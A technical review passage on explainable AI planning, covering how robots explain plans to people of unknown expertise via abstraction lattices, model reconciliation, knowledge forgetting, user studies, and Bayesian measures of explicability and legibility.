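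The simulated learners started with similar knowledge, differed only in how well they learned, and didn't talk to each other. Jayaraman and colleagues based the learning rates on data from people, but no people took part in the group lessons. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) tested one-on-one teaching with people in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, adapting each demonstration to the learner's earlier answers. This reduced the regret in participants' test answers (how far they fell short of the best answers) by 43% compared with a baseline.

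## Explaining to a person of unknown expertise

So far, every listener has described the task with the same kinds of facts as the robot. The supervisor was wrong about whether the corridor was clear, but she knew that a robot can't drive through rubble. A newcomer may not know that a robot's battery level or the position of its grip matters. These facts are then missing from the newcomer's model, and the robot usually doesn't know how many are missing.

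Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, in *Hierarchical Expertise Level Modeling for User Specific Contrastive Explanations* (2018), represented the model of a person of unknown expertise as an abstraction of the agent's own planning model, with some facts left out. They revised and extended the method in *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (2021). In both versions, the agent answers only the foils that the person raises.

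### A lattice for a rover

The main example is a Mars rover that has to collect a rock sample. Taking the sample requires a battery level above 75%, and the battery is low, so the rover drives to its lander to recharge, then drives to the rock and takes the sample. The rover also has an action for charging from solar cells, but this requires active solar panels, and its panels are off.

Sreedharan and colleagues leave a fact out of this model by deleting it everywhere it appears. Without "the battery is above 75%", sampling no longer requires a charged battery and recharging no longer provides one. Deleting a fact can remove an obstacle from a plan but never add one, so every plan valid in the rover's model remains valid in the abstraction. Anyone with such a model will agree that the rover's plan works, although the trip to the lander may look pointless to them.

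If an observer may be unaware of the battery requirement, the solar panels or both, there are four possible models. The table shows what happens to two alternative plans in each model.

| Facts in the observer's model | Drive to the rock and take the sample | Drive to the rock, charge from solar cells, take the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Works | Works |
| Battery only | Fails: battery too low | Works |
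| Solar panels only | Works | Fails: panels are off |
| Both (the rover's own model) | Fails: battery too low | Fails: panels are off |

These models form a lattice. The rover's own model is at the bottom, the model with neither fact is at the top, and the other two are in between. Each step up removes one fact, and each step down restores one. With n facts, the full lattice contains 2ⁿ models.

### What a question reveals

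Suppose an operator asks why the rover doesn't drive straight to the rock. She must think this plan would work, and it works only in the two models without the battery fact, so her question rules out the other two. If an engineer asks why the rover doesn't drive to the rock and charge from its solar cells there, his question rules out the two models that include the solar panels.

The engineer presumably knows about the battery, since he thought of charging it. But the method can't infer this, because his plan also works in the top model, where charging is unnecessary but harmless. A foil can show that a person is unaware of a fact, but not that they know one.

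The journal article, unlike the conference paper, also states this point in a general form. If a foil works in one model, it also works in every model above that one. The most abstract models that remain after any set of foils, called the minimal abstraction set, therefore always come from the top of the original lattice. In a full lattice, this set contains only the top model. If the designer has excluded some combinations of facts, several models may have nothing above them, and a foil can eliminate some of these. The journal article's rover example has five facts, and the operator's question leaves seven models, two of which are at the top.

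### Answering the most ignorant observer

The agent can look for an explanation that works in the minimal abstraction set and ignore the other models. Suppose the rover tells the operator about the battery. If she had the top model, she now has the model with only the battery fact, where her plan fails. If she already knew about the solar panels, her new model is more detailed than the battery-only model. Extra detail can't make a failed plan work, so her plan also fails there.

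For this argument to hold, the person's model must be in the lattice, so everything they know must be correct. Restoring any single missing fact to any model in the lattice must also produce another model in the lattice. Sreedharan and colleagues call a lattice with this property "proposition conserving". Finally, the foil must fail in the agent's own model, because otherwise even a full explanation wouldn't refute it.

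The agent's uncertainty about the operator's model does not make the explanation longer. Her plan works in her own model, so no fact she already knows can be why it fails. A shortest explanation contains only facts that help refute a foil, so all of them must be new to her.

The shortest explanation therefore depends on the question, not on who asks it. This fits poorly with the journal article's opening example, in which a rover returns to base before observing a sandstorm and an operator asks why it didn't go straight to the vantage point. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest telling the operator that the rover must first drop off its samples, whereas an engineer might prefer to hear that its motors need recalibrating every 20 miles. But if both ask the same question, the basic method gives them both whichever explanation needs fewer updates. They get different answers only if they propose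 different plans, as in the rock-sample example, where the operator hears about the battery and the engineer about the solar panels.

### Finding the cheapest set of facts

Restoring one fact can take several model updates, because the agent has to describe every action that involves it. Sreedharan and colleagues count the updates each fact requires and look for the set of facts that refutes all the person's foils with the fewest updates in total.

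One fact is always enough to refute one foil. A plan fails if an action has an unmet precondition or if part of the goal is unmet at the end. Whether a fact is true at a given moment depends only on its initial value and on what earlier actions did to it. The agent can therefore test each fact separately.

Both versions of the paper state this property, but it holds only in the later one. In the 2018 version, an action with an unmet precondition has no effect and the plan continues. Suppose an observer doesn't know about the battery requirement or that the goal includes a rock sample. If the rover tells her only about the battery, she will think it skips the sampling step and still achieves every goal she knows of. If it tells her only about the sample, she will think it can collect one. The rover has to tell her both facts to refute her plan. In the 2021 version, a plan fails as soon as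 one of its actions can't run, so telling her about the battery is enough.

With several foils, choosing the facts becomes a set cover problem, where the goal is to cover a list of items with as few of the available groups as possible. The items are the foils, and each group contains the foils that one fact refutes. Sreedharan and colleagues show that any set cover problem can take this form, and the agent can quickly check a proposed set of facts against each foil, so deciding whether k facts are enough is NP-complete. This is probably easier than model reconciliation with a known human model, which is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

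A greedy algorithm avoids the full search by picking, at each step, the fact with the lowest cost per newly refuted foil. Suppose the operator proposes three plans, none of which includes a recharge. Plans 1 and 2 also put a rock in a storage compartment that is already full, and plan 3 uses a camera that the rover hasn't calibrated.

| Fact | Updates | Plans refuted | Updates per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
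| Battery level | 5 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1.67 |
| Storage compartment | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| Camera calibration | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The algorithm starts with the storage compartment, which takes 1.5 updates per plan refuted. That leaves only plan 3. Refuting it takes five updates with the battery and three with the camera, so the algorithm chooses the camera. It uses six updates in total, although the battery alone would have refuted all three plans with five.

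According to both versions of the paper, the greedy explanation needs at most ln k times the fewest updates possible, where k is the largest number of foils that a single fact can refute. This bound is slightly too low. In the example, k is 3 and the best explanation needs 5 updates, so the bound is about 5.5, but the greedy explanation needs 6. With k = 1, the bound would be zero. The standard factor for greedy set cover is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which is at most 1 + ln k. It gives a limit of about 9.2 updates for the example.

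Answering only the foils a person raises also has a drawback. After the greedy explanation, the operator still doesn't know about the battery, so she might next propose a plan that empties the compartment and calibrates the camera but doesn't recharge. The rover would then have to give the remaining five updates, and she would have heard all eleven. But the explanations are monotonic, because restoring more facts never makes a refuted plan work again.

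### Results on five benchmark domains

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on 30 problems from each of five standard planning domains. For each problem, they randomly chose half of the domain's predicates as things a person might not know. A predicate is a general kind of fact, such as whether a rover has a soil analysis from a site, and it covers every rover and site in the problem. To create foils, they picked random models from the lattice and generated plans that worked in those models but not in the agent's own.

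These are the average results with four foils:

| Domain | Updates to explain everything | Optimal: updates | Optimal: seconds | Greedy: updates | Greedy: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 90.7 | 17.19 | 24.99 | 18.45 | 10.34 |
| Rover | 192.83 | 10.87 | 203.83 | 11.42 | 49.32 |
| Satellite | 62.73 | 43.27 | 18.67 | 43.88 | 5.85 |
| Woodworking | 154 | 28.62 | 24.70 | 30.41 | 12.13 |
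| Sokoban | 220.69 | 136.41 | 8.75 | 141.93 | 5.23 |

In Rover, the greedy explanations were 5% longer than the optimal ones, but the algorithm found them in about a quarter of the time. They were at most about 7% longer in any domain. A third method, which used greedy estimates to guide a fuller search, found explanations as short as the optimal ones and took 11% less time than the unguided search on these Rover problems.

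The greedy algorithm isn't always the fastest, because it first has to compute which facts refute which foils. With one foil in the Rover domain, the greedy algorithm took 19.18 seconds and the unguided search took 7.86. In all five domains, the optimal explanations for a single foil contained exactly one predicate, as the theory predicts.

How much the agent can leave out depends on the domain. The optimal explanations used 6% of the available updates in Rover, but 69% in Satellite and 62% in Sokoban. Satellite had only four predicates that the person might not know and Sokoban only three, and refuting four foils took more than two of them on average. But the 136 updates in the Sokoban explanations come from only about 2.2 predicates, so a person might need to hear just two or three general statements.

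An early preprint, *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (2018), swaps two column labels in its results table, so the Rover problems appear to have about 169 unknown predicates and to need only 12 updates for a full explanation. The conference and journal versions label the columns correctly.

The results show that the search is practical for problems of this size, at least when nobody needs an immediate answer. They don't show how often real people fit the search's assumption. Every foil came from a model in the lattice, so the simulated observers sometimes lacked knowledge but never held false beliefs.

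### The robot that puts away groceries

*Plan Explanation Through Search in an Abstract Model Space* (Sreedharan, Madhusoodanan and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates the approach on a real robot with an arm. The robot has to put a bottle of tablets in the medicine cabinet, put a jar of sugar on a high shelf, and hand a can of energy drink to a person. With the jar where it is, the robot can't find a grip that would let it place the jar on the shelf, so its plan leaves that step to the person.

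When a novice asks why the robot doesn't finish the job itself, the explanation is that it can't reach the shelf. When an expert asks why it doesn't use a particular low grip on the jar, the explanation is that the robot would hit the table, and a simulation can show the collision.

Here the question does reveal something about what the expert knows. The more abstract models in this lattice don't contain grips, only a single fact, "reachable", which stands for a suitable arm position and a collision-free path. A plan that specifies a low grip can't come from such a model.

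To present simple ideas before technical ones, the designers gave up the proposition-conserving property and chose the order in which details appear. The journal article describes the drawbacks of such a lattice. Someone has to specify the whole lattice in advance, and the greedy algorithm no longer applies. If only a technical detail can refute the foil, the search has to go through all the simpler levels first and may pick up irrelevant facts on the way.

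To avoid these problems, Sreedharan and colleagues propose adding the missing models automatically and attaching a penalty to each fact. A fact's penalty grows with the cost of the simpler facts that the designer placed before it, so the agent uses technical facts only when simpler ones aren't enough. They didn't test this version separately. Also, if an engineer and a novice asked the same question, the engineer wouldn't get a more technical answer unless the designer had prepared a separate lattice or separate costs for engineers.

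### Alternatives that work but take longer

All these foils fail outright. A person may also suggest a plan that would work but take longer. Suppose the robot with the parcel takes the ten-minute atrium route, and the supervisor asks why it didn't use the corridor. The corridor normally takes four minutes, but rubble and a wet floor each add five.

In the journal version, the agent states the cost of its plan, and its explanation must make every foil either fail or cost more than that plan. Leaving out a fact leaves out any extra cost that depends on it, so a plan never has a higher cost in a more abstract model than in a more detailed one. An explanation that works for the observer with the most abstract model therefore works for observers with any other model in the lattice.

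However, it may no longer be the shortest one for the person who asked. If the supervisor already knows about the wet floor, she expects the corridor to take nine minutes, and hearing about the rubble is enough to change her mind. Someone who knows about neither problem expects four minutes and needs to hear about both. A robot that plans its explanation for the second person would tell the supervisor about the floor unnecessarily. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that the greedy guarantee no longer applies, and the example shows why. Neither fact alone is enough to change the second person's mind, but the two together are.

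### Why robustness costs so little here

In the two-model test for conformant explanations, the lattice's top model corresponds to M_max and the agent's own model to M_min. The agent's plan is valid in its own model by assumption, so the agent can skip the validity check. It doesn't have to find an optimal plan for the top model either, because it only needs to check the foils.

The agent can also safely underestimate what the person knows. An explanation that refutes a foil still works if the person knows more than the agent assumed, as Sreedharan and colleagues point out in their 2024 book. In the extreme case, the agent can assume that the person knows nothing about the task and therefore thinks any plan would work.

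This depends on the person being ignorant but not mistaken. Leaving facts out of a model can make a person too optimistic about what a robot can do, but never too pessimistic. The supervisor who wrongly thinks the basement door is locked doesn't fit anywhere in the lattice. If the robot's plan went through the basement, she would think it was impossible, but a robot that assumed she was merely ignorant would see no need to defend its plan.

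The method also requires someone to ask a question, whereas an agent can give a conformant explanation before anyone objects. The foil must be a complete sequence of actions. A supervisor who asks "why not the corridor?" has specified only part of a plan, so her question covers every plan that uses the corridor. In separate work, Sreedharan and colleagues extended the method to such partial foils by building the person's condition into each model, but they used only the slower, unguided search.

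### Other ways of adapting to expertise

Another approach is to estimate a person's expertise from data about other people. In *Not all users are the same*, Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2021) criticise both explanation methods that ignore the user and those that require a specific model of each user. Their system first clusters data about users to group them into types. During a conversation, it works out the current user's type and adjusts its explanations, treating this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard framework for making decisions when part of the situation is hidden. Unlike the basic lattice method, it could give a novice and an engineer different answers to the same question. But it needs suitable data, and it may serve people poorly if they don't resemble any of the types.

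*Mind the Prompt* (2026) uses a POMDP to adjust the instructions for a language model that writes the explanations. The system has profiles for experts and non-experts and maintains probabilities for the user's hidden cognitive state. It chooses the level of detail, tone and format that make the user most likely to accept the explanation. Acceptance is a weaker standard than refuting a foil, since a person may accept a well-written explanation that doesn't show what is wrong with their alternative.

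Krarup, Coles and colleagues use abstraction to find out why one plan costs more than another in *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (2026). Suppose a user wants a delivery to go by a second truck, which is too heavy for a bridge and has to take a longer route. If the two plans cost the same after the program deletes the bridge's weight limit, the limit explains the difference. The program prefers deletions that close the gap without changing the cost of the original plan, because Krarup, Coles and colleagues found in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (2026) that people tend to choose such details in their own explanations.

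Krarup and colleagues object that earlier methods, including the lattice, don't consider which abstractions people find useful. The objection applies to Sreedharan and colleagues' search, which compares explanations only by the number of updates they require. The search could choose an obscure detail about the rover's motors over the battery level because fewer actions depend on the motors.

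## Whether simplified explanations help people, and what happens when their beliefs are wrong

The search over a lattice relies on the assumption that people find an explanation easier to use if it mentions fewer facts. Sreedharan and colleagues tested this in their 2021 article with a version of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes a box to a target. In their version, the player first had to turn on a switch. The 28 participants, all students at Arizona State University, knew which actions they could take but not what the actions required or achieved.

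Whenever a player tried an impossible action, the program showed an explanation. Half the players saw the full state of the game and the complete planning model. The other half saw an abstraction built around one fact, which the program picked at random from the action's unmet preconditions. If they failed again, the program added another fact to the abstraction. Afterwards, all players filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on six aspects of workload.

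| | Full model | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 200.9 seconds | 163.5 seconds |
| Overall workload | 10.15 | 8.43 |
| Workload from mental demand | 2.90 | 1.41 |
| Workload from concern about performance | 1.19 | 1.71 |

Mental demand accounts for most of the difference in workload, as the researchers had expected. They call the differences significant, but they report no statistical test and no measure of how much the players' results varied. With 14 people in each group, a few slow players could have produced a gap of 37 seconds.

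The study also does not address unknown expertise. All the players started out ignorant of the same rules, and the program took its facts from the failed action instead of searching for an explanation that would suit several possible players. The study shows at most that a few relevant facts are easier to use than the whole model.

### When someone has the facts but can't follow them

A person can know everything a robot knows and still not see why its plan is best. *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2025) calls this an inferential capability gap. Its example is a robot chef that says it can't bake a cake. The reason is simply that the robot has no whisk, but handing over its planning model would not help a person see this, because the model also covers arm movements, the chance of dropping things and every appliance the robot can operate.

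They simplify the model in four ways:

- **Leaving out facts.** The robot ignores its arm movements. If mixing produces smooth batter half the time and bubbly batter a quarter of the time, leaving out the bubbles gives a 75% chance of batter.
- **Ignoring chance.** Each possible outcome becomes a separate action, so the robot can simply choose the outcome in which mixing works.
- **Using an earlier goal.** Every way of baking the cake requires batter, so the robot only explains why it can't make batter.
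- **Leaving out irrelevant actions.** The robot doesn't mention industrial mixers, because it is in a house.

Each change can make the task easier but never harder, so the lowest expected cost can't rise and the best chance of success can't fall. If the robot can't make batter in the simplified model, it can't bake a cake in the full one. The explanation includes a sample attempt that fails at the mixing step. The robot must also tell the user that the model is a simplification.

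Ideally, the robot would try every combination of changes and choose the one that the person finds easiest to check. Nobody knows how to calculate that, so the researchers use a planning program's solution time as a rough substitute. Their faster search works as follows:

1. Start with a model that contains only the facts in the goal.
2. Add facts until the model is detailed enough to answer the question.
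3. Among the models with the fewest facts, choose the one that is easiest for the program to solve.
4. Try ignoring chance, then using an earlier goal, then leaving out irrelevant actions. Keep each change if the model still answers the question.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the four changes on 180 people recruited online, 30 for each version of an explanation. Participants read a dialogue in which a traveler asks why a trip to board a flight can't take just an hour. They then chose from five options for speeding up the trip, two of which were correct. The table leaves out people who ran out of time or failed a question checking that they had read the instructions.

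| Explanation | Characters | Correct answers | Satisfied | Average time, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four simplifications | 1,493 | 22 of 27 | 85% | 238 seconds |
| Chance left in | 1,805 | 23 of 27 | 81% | 281 seconds |
| Irrelevant actions left in | 2,274 | 24 of 27 | 81% | 370 seconds |
| Original goal kept | 2,429 | 17 of 24 | 67% | 249 seconds |
| All facts kept | 3,211 | 20 of 24 | 67% | 300 seconds |
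| Full model | 4,596 | 18 of 21 | 90% | 394 seconds |

People took less time with the simplified explanation than with the full model (p = 0.0004). Having less to read probably explains part of this difference, but not all of it, because people took longer with the irrelevant actions than with the extra facts, even though the text with the irrelevant actions was shorter.

The effect on accuracy is less clear. The researchers describe a drastic reduction in correct answers with the full model, from 22 to 18. But among the people in the table, a slightly higher share answered correctly with the full model (86%) than with the simplified version (81%). The simplified version does better only if the people left out of the table count as failures, in which case 73% of its original 30 participants answered correctly, compared with 60% for the full model. Counting them as failures may be fair for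 those who ran out of time, but less so for those who hadn't read the instructions.

Of these simplifications, the lattice uses only one, leaving out facts. People took about a minute longer when these facts were left in (p = 0.029) and more than two minutes longer when irrelevant actions were left in (p = 0.002). The result for facts would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for five comparisons.

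People were most satisfied with the full model, which took them the longest. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that its length impressed them. A robot that judged its explanations by people's satisfaction might therefore learn to say too much.

The search can be slow. It took more than three hours on average in Zenotravel, a domain about air travel. On problems from the Elevators domain, it took about ten seconds and reduced the average size of the model from 75 to 8 and the time needed to solve it from 58 seconds to about one second.

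### Forgetting a term but keeping what follows from it

Dropping the battery from the rover's model in the lattice also removes the need to recharge. *PLEASE* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2023) instead uses knowledge forgetting, which removes a term but keeps its consequences for everything else.

Suppose a robot can explain its detour with three statements:

- There is rubble in the corridor.
- If there is rubble in the corridor, the clearance margin is negative.
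- If the clearance margin is negative, the robot can't use the corridor.

The supervisor has never heard of a clearance margin, so the robot forgets the term. It keeps the first statement and combines the other two into "if there is rubble in the corridor, the robot can't use it". In symbols, {r, r → m, m → u} becomes {r, r → u}. The explanation is one statement shorter, and the conclusion u still follows.

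More generally, to forget a term, the robot keeps all statements that don't contain it. It then combines every statement in which the term is true with every one in which it is false, and discards the originals. Every earlier conclusion that doesn't mention the term still follows. If the rover forgot the battery, it could still tell a newcomer that it has to visit the lander before taking a sample.

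Forgetting too much makes an explanation empty. If the robot also forgot the rubble, only "the robot can't use the corridor" would remain, which just repeats the conclusion. Forgetting can also make an explanation longer. If three statements lead to a term and three others follow from it, forgetting the term replaces six statements with as many as nine.

PLEASE assumes that the agent knows which task-related words the person understands and any beliefs it can confidently attribute to them. Vasileiou and Yeoh see this as a compromise. A human model containing only what the agent is sure of may be almost empty and lead to very long explanations, while guessing the rest risks explanations that make no sense to the person. The person may also know a word without knowing how it bears on the task. For example, the supervisor may know what a lift is without knowing that the robot could use one.

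The program takes a model reconciliation explanation from an existing system and tries forgetting different sets of unfamiliar terms until the explanation is within a length limit. If no set works, it moves on to the next explanation. It never forgets terms the person knows or terms in the conclusion. It stops as soon as the explanation is short enough, so some unfamiliar terms may remain.

Vasileiou and Yeoh tested the method on twelve problems from four planning domains. With a limit of about 60% of the original length, one explanation in Logistics went from 12 statements to 7, and one in a purchasing domain went from 85 to 51. Most runs took between a fraction of a second and three minutes, and nearly all of that time went to finding the original explanation. The researchers chose the limits themselves, so these results show that the method can shorten explanations, but not how short people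 want them to be.

They also asked 120 people to imagine supervising a robot that had sent them unexpected data. To control what participants understood, they replaced some words in the robot's explanation with Greek letters and told different groups what one, two or three of the letters meant. Half of each group received an explanation that used only terms they knew, and the other half received the standard explanation.

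Participants rated on a five-point scale whether the explanation had helped them understand the robot's decision. With one known letter, the personalized explanation averaged 3.90 and the standard one 2.65. With two, the averages were 4.45 and 2.60, and with three, they were 3.60 and 2.70. The personalized version did significantly better on all seven questions in the first two groups, but on only three questions in the last group.

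It is unsurprising that people didn't prefer an explanation full of undefined symbols. The study also measured only opinions, which can be misleading, as the satisfaction ratings for the full travel model suggest. Because the researchers had taught the participants their vocabulary, the program didn't have to work out which words they knew.

Another way to simplify is to group details, as in "water or mud". Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, taught just under 100 people to classify imaginary flowers, mushrooms and cacti. They compared explanations that left out details that made no difference to the answer, explanations that grouped details, and explanations that did both. Participants then classified new examples without help.

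Grouping improved accuracy, both alone (p = 0.009) and combined with removal (p = 0.016). Removal alone had no significant effect on accuracy. It sped people up significantly, compared with the full explanation, only when combined with grouping. With only 15 people in the removal group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its task, classifying plants, is also simpler than judging a plan. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that mentioning fewer facts always makes an explanation clearer.

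### The details people choose to mention

*People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) provides some evidence that people plan using a simplified picture of a task, which leaves things out but contains enough to solve it. In the experiments, this theory predicted which obstacles in a maze people were aware of and could later recall. A person may therefore overlook a fact they already know, in which case a brief reminder would be enough.

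In their 2026 user study, Krarup and colleagues looked at what people mention when they explain plans to others. They gave 20 people four planning tasks and asked them to explain why a restriction made each plan slower or impossible. In one task, a driver has to deliver meat that spoils after 21 minutes without refrigeration, and participants had to explain why the job takes longer with an unrefrigerated truck.

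The researchers matched each reason to something they could delete from the planning model, such as the need for refrigeration or the time a drive takes. They then solved the problem again without it and calculated two scores:

convergence = 1 − (cost difference after the deletion ÷ cost difference before it)

perturbation = change in the original plan's cost ÷ the original plan's cost

Suppose the original delivery takes 20 minutes, but a heavier truck takes 30 because a bridge has a weight limit. If deleting the limit cuts the heavier truck's time to 20 minutes, convergence is 1 and perturbation is 0. Deleting all driving time also removes the difference, but only by changing the whole task. If both deliveries then take 5 minutes, convergence is still 1, but perturbation is 0.75.

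The researchers found 265 details they could delete, spread across 151 of the 160 explanations. Of these details, 60% had a convergence of 1, and four fifths of that group also had a perturbation of 0. Another 48 details made no difference to the gap, so people often gave reasons that were wrong or irrelevant.

Krarup and colleagues conclude that people use abstractions to explain differences between plans. This conclusion partly results from how the researchers coded the answers, because almost any reason that mentions a feature of the task corresponds to something in the model. The details people chose are more informative. The study's statistical tests also treat the 265 details as independent, although they came from only 20 people.

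The details only partly match the facts that a lattice drops. The closest are the 114 conditions on actions, but the researchers could delete a single condition from a single action, whereas a lattice removes a fact from the whole model. Another 101 details were about how long actions take, which the basic lattice doesn't represent.

The 2021 extension to slower alternatives covers some of these cases. In one domain where Sreedharan and colleagues tested it, stacking a block on an unsteady one carried a much higher penalty, and the fact that the block was unsteady was enough to explain why the alternative was worse. But if a drive is slow simply because it is long, there is no such fact to mention.

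Another difference is that the lattice finds a fact that is enough to make the foil fail, whereas Krarup and colleagues' method finds details whose removal would make the foil as good as the original plan. Suppose a rover's battery is too low for the foil and its storage compartment is also full. An explanation from the lattice would include whichever problem takes fewer updates to explain, but Krarup and colleagues' method would have to remove both. People didn't clearly favor either approach. Of the 151 explanations, 71 contained one detail and 80 contained several.

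Designers who know which details a group of users prefers can use the lattice's penalties to favor those details. For the robot that puts away groceries, suppose explaining "the shelf is within reach" takes two updates, and explaining a fact about grips, which must come after it, takes three more. If each fact's penalty equals the number of updates needed to explain it and everything that must come before it, then adding the fact's own updates to its penalty gives 2 + 2 = 4 for reach and 3 + 5 = 8 for the grip.

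Krarup and colleagues based a program on this study. It saves time by ignoring the order of deletions and never adding deletions to a set that already closes the gap. In tests on 42 planning problems, the average time to the first usable explanation fell from 323 to 218 seconds when the program started with the deletions that changed the original plan least.

The restrictions in those tests were random and didn't come from people's questions. The researchers also acknowledge that an explanation may resemble one a person would give and still not satisfy people. The program has no model of the listener, so it would explain the weight limit even to the engineer who set it.

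### When beliefs are wrong

The basic lattice cannot represent false beliefs, which also make a person's questions harder to interpret. Suppose an operator knows that sampling a rock takes a charged battery but wrongly thinks the battery is full. She asks why the rover doesn't drive straight to the rock. Someone who had never heard of the battery requirement might ask the same question, so an explainer can no longer infer from it which facts are missing from her model.

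In their 2021 article, Sreedharan and colleagues deal with this by assuming that she could be wrong about anything. The agent starts from a model with no facts and looks for facts that would make her plan fail. It then tells her whether those facts are true at the start, which actions need them and which actions change them. Once she knows this about the battery, she can see that it is too low for the sample, so her plan fails whatever she believes about the solar panels or the storage compartment.

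The agent doesn't need to know which mistakes she has made, or even how likely each one is. But Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations can be much longer than those for a known human model. If explaining the battery takes five updates, she hears all five, although "the battery is low" would have been enough. The researchers didn't test this version separately, because it uses the same search as the basic method.

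In this version, the robot still only answers questions, so it won't defend its plan to someone who believes the plan is impossible but says nothing. The guarantee also doesn't hold if the person believes in something that isn't in the robot's model.

PLEASE can ask people to give up false beliefs, but only if the agent already knows about them. If the supervisor mistakenly thinks somebody cleared the rubble this morning and the robot doesn't know she believes this, it will tell her about the rubble without addressing her reason for doubting it's there.

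People who accept a correction may change more of their beliefs than the robot intended. In one experiment in *Human-Aware Belief Revision* (2024), participants received an explanation, supposedly from a trustworthy source, for an inconsistency in what they had been told. On average, they revised more than one belief, although they could have changed only one. Model reconciliation assumes that an update changes only the belief it mentions. But an operator who learns that her display was wrong about the battery might also stop trusting what it says about the lander. She would still see why the rover can't drive straight to the rock, but she might now doubt that the rover can recharge at the lander.

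## Choosing actions when the observer's expectations are uncertain

A robot can also change what people believe by choosing one route over another, without giving them any message. To do this deliberately, it has to predict how an observer will interpret what she sees.

If the robot turns away from the corridor, the supervisor may conclude that the corridor is blocked if she was unsure whether it was clear, but she is more likely to conclude that the robot is faulty if she is certain that it is clear. The robot can predict her reaction if it knows how sure she is. Often it doesn't know, so it is uncertain about her while she is uncertain about it. Nearly all the research concerns the observer's uncertainty and assumes that the agent knows exactly how she reasons.

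### An observer with several hypotheses

*A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) describes an observer who holds several hypotheses about the agent, each a complete model with its own goal, costs and initial state. As she watches, she uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the hypotheses that made the behaviour likely and lower the others.

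One hypothesis, M⁰, stands for "something I have not thought of". It treats the agent as random, so every possible behaviour is equally likely. M⁰ starts with a low probability, which rises whenever the agent does something that none of the other hypotheses predicted.

For example, suppose the supervisor knows about the rubble but not whether the parcel is for the laboratory or the archive. The robot can start through the middle of the atrium, along either side of it, or out through the yard. She expects it to prefer quick routes, and each extra minute halves the probability she gives to a route. (This is a version of the "noisy rational" model, in which a route's probability is proportional to e^(−β × cost), with β = ln 2.)

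| First stretch | Minutes to laboratory | Minutes to archive | Probability if laboratory | Probability if archive | Probability under M⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 10 | 10 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Laboratory side | 11 | 14 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Archive side | 14 | 11 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Yard | 20 | 26 | 0.0006 | 0.00001 | 0.25 |

She starts with a probability of 0.45 for each room and 0.1 for M⁰. If the robot sets off along the laboratory side, she multiplies each starting probability by the matching entry in the table:

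- laboratory: 0.45 × 0.32 = 0.144
- archive: 0.45 × 0.04 = 0.018
- M⁰: 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025

These add up to 0.187. Dividing by that total gives 0.77 for the laboratory, 0.10 for the archive and 0.13 for M⁰. The same calculation for the other routes gives:

| First stretch | Laboratory | Archive | M⁰ | Laboratory, if she never considers M⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
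| Laboratory side | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Archive side | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Yard | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Sreedharan and colleagues define three measures in these terms. Each is a cost that the agent adds up over the steps of its behaviour, with a weight for each step:

- **Explicability:** the probability of M⁰, given what the observer has seen so far.
- **Legibility:** 1 minus the probability of the agent's true goal, or of whatever other feature of its model it wants to reveal.
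- **Predictability:** 1 minus the probability of what the agent will actually do next, up to the end.

The middle route is the most explicable, although it reveals nothing about the goal. Explicability only requires that some hypothesis accounts for the behaviour, not that the observer knows which one. Predictability differs again. In Sreedharan and colleagues' example, an office robot delivers either coffee or mail, and one of its routes leaves only a single way to finish, whichever it is carrying. An observer can then predict the rest of the trip without knowing the goal. (Their formula for predictability weights the hypotheses by their starting probabilities, but it should use the updated ones.)

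Earlier definitions of legibility leave out M⁰, which makes the yard the most legible route. The trip is far too long for either room, but especially for the archive, so the observer becomes 98% sure that the goal is the laboratory. Including M⁰ lets her suspect that something has gone wrong, and her confidence in the laboratory falls to 1%. In general, inexplicable behaviour is also illegible, because the probabilities add up to 1 and any probability given to M⁰ is unavailable for the true goal.

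How much M⁰ gains depends on how the modeller lists the possible behaviours. If the list had eight first stretches instead of four, with the four new ones as far-fetched as the yard, M⁰ would give each a probability of 0.125. The laboratory side would then leave M⁰ at about 0.07 instead of 0.13, although that route had not changed.

The account also covers only a single encounter. After one surprise, a person may form a new hypothesis and be less surprised the next time, but M⁰ doesn't specify that hypothesis. Sreedharan and colleagues propose this account of how people interpret robots on the basis of definitions and examples, and they report no experiments.

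### Planning with a reward for beliefs

The Bayesian account tells the agent how to score a route, but not how to search for a good one when its actions may go wrong. In 2021, Miura and Zilberstein, in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, adapted the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model for planning under chance. In an ordinary MDP, the agent receives a reward that depends on its situation and its action. In an observer-aware MDP, or OAMDP, the reward can also depend on what somebody thinks of the agent. Its definition has eight parts, ⟨S, A, T, γ, ι, Θ, B, R⟩:

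- S, A and ι are the states, the actions and the initial state.
- T gives the probability of each next state after an action.
- γ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.
- Θ is the set of types the agent might have, such as possible goals or abilities.
- B is the belief function. It takes the history of states and actions so far and returns the probability that the observer gives to each type.
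- R is the reward, which depends on the state, the action and the observer's belief.

The agent looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of

R(s₀, a₀, B(h₀)) + γ R(s₁, a₁, B(h₁)) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, B(h₂)) + …

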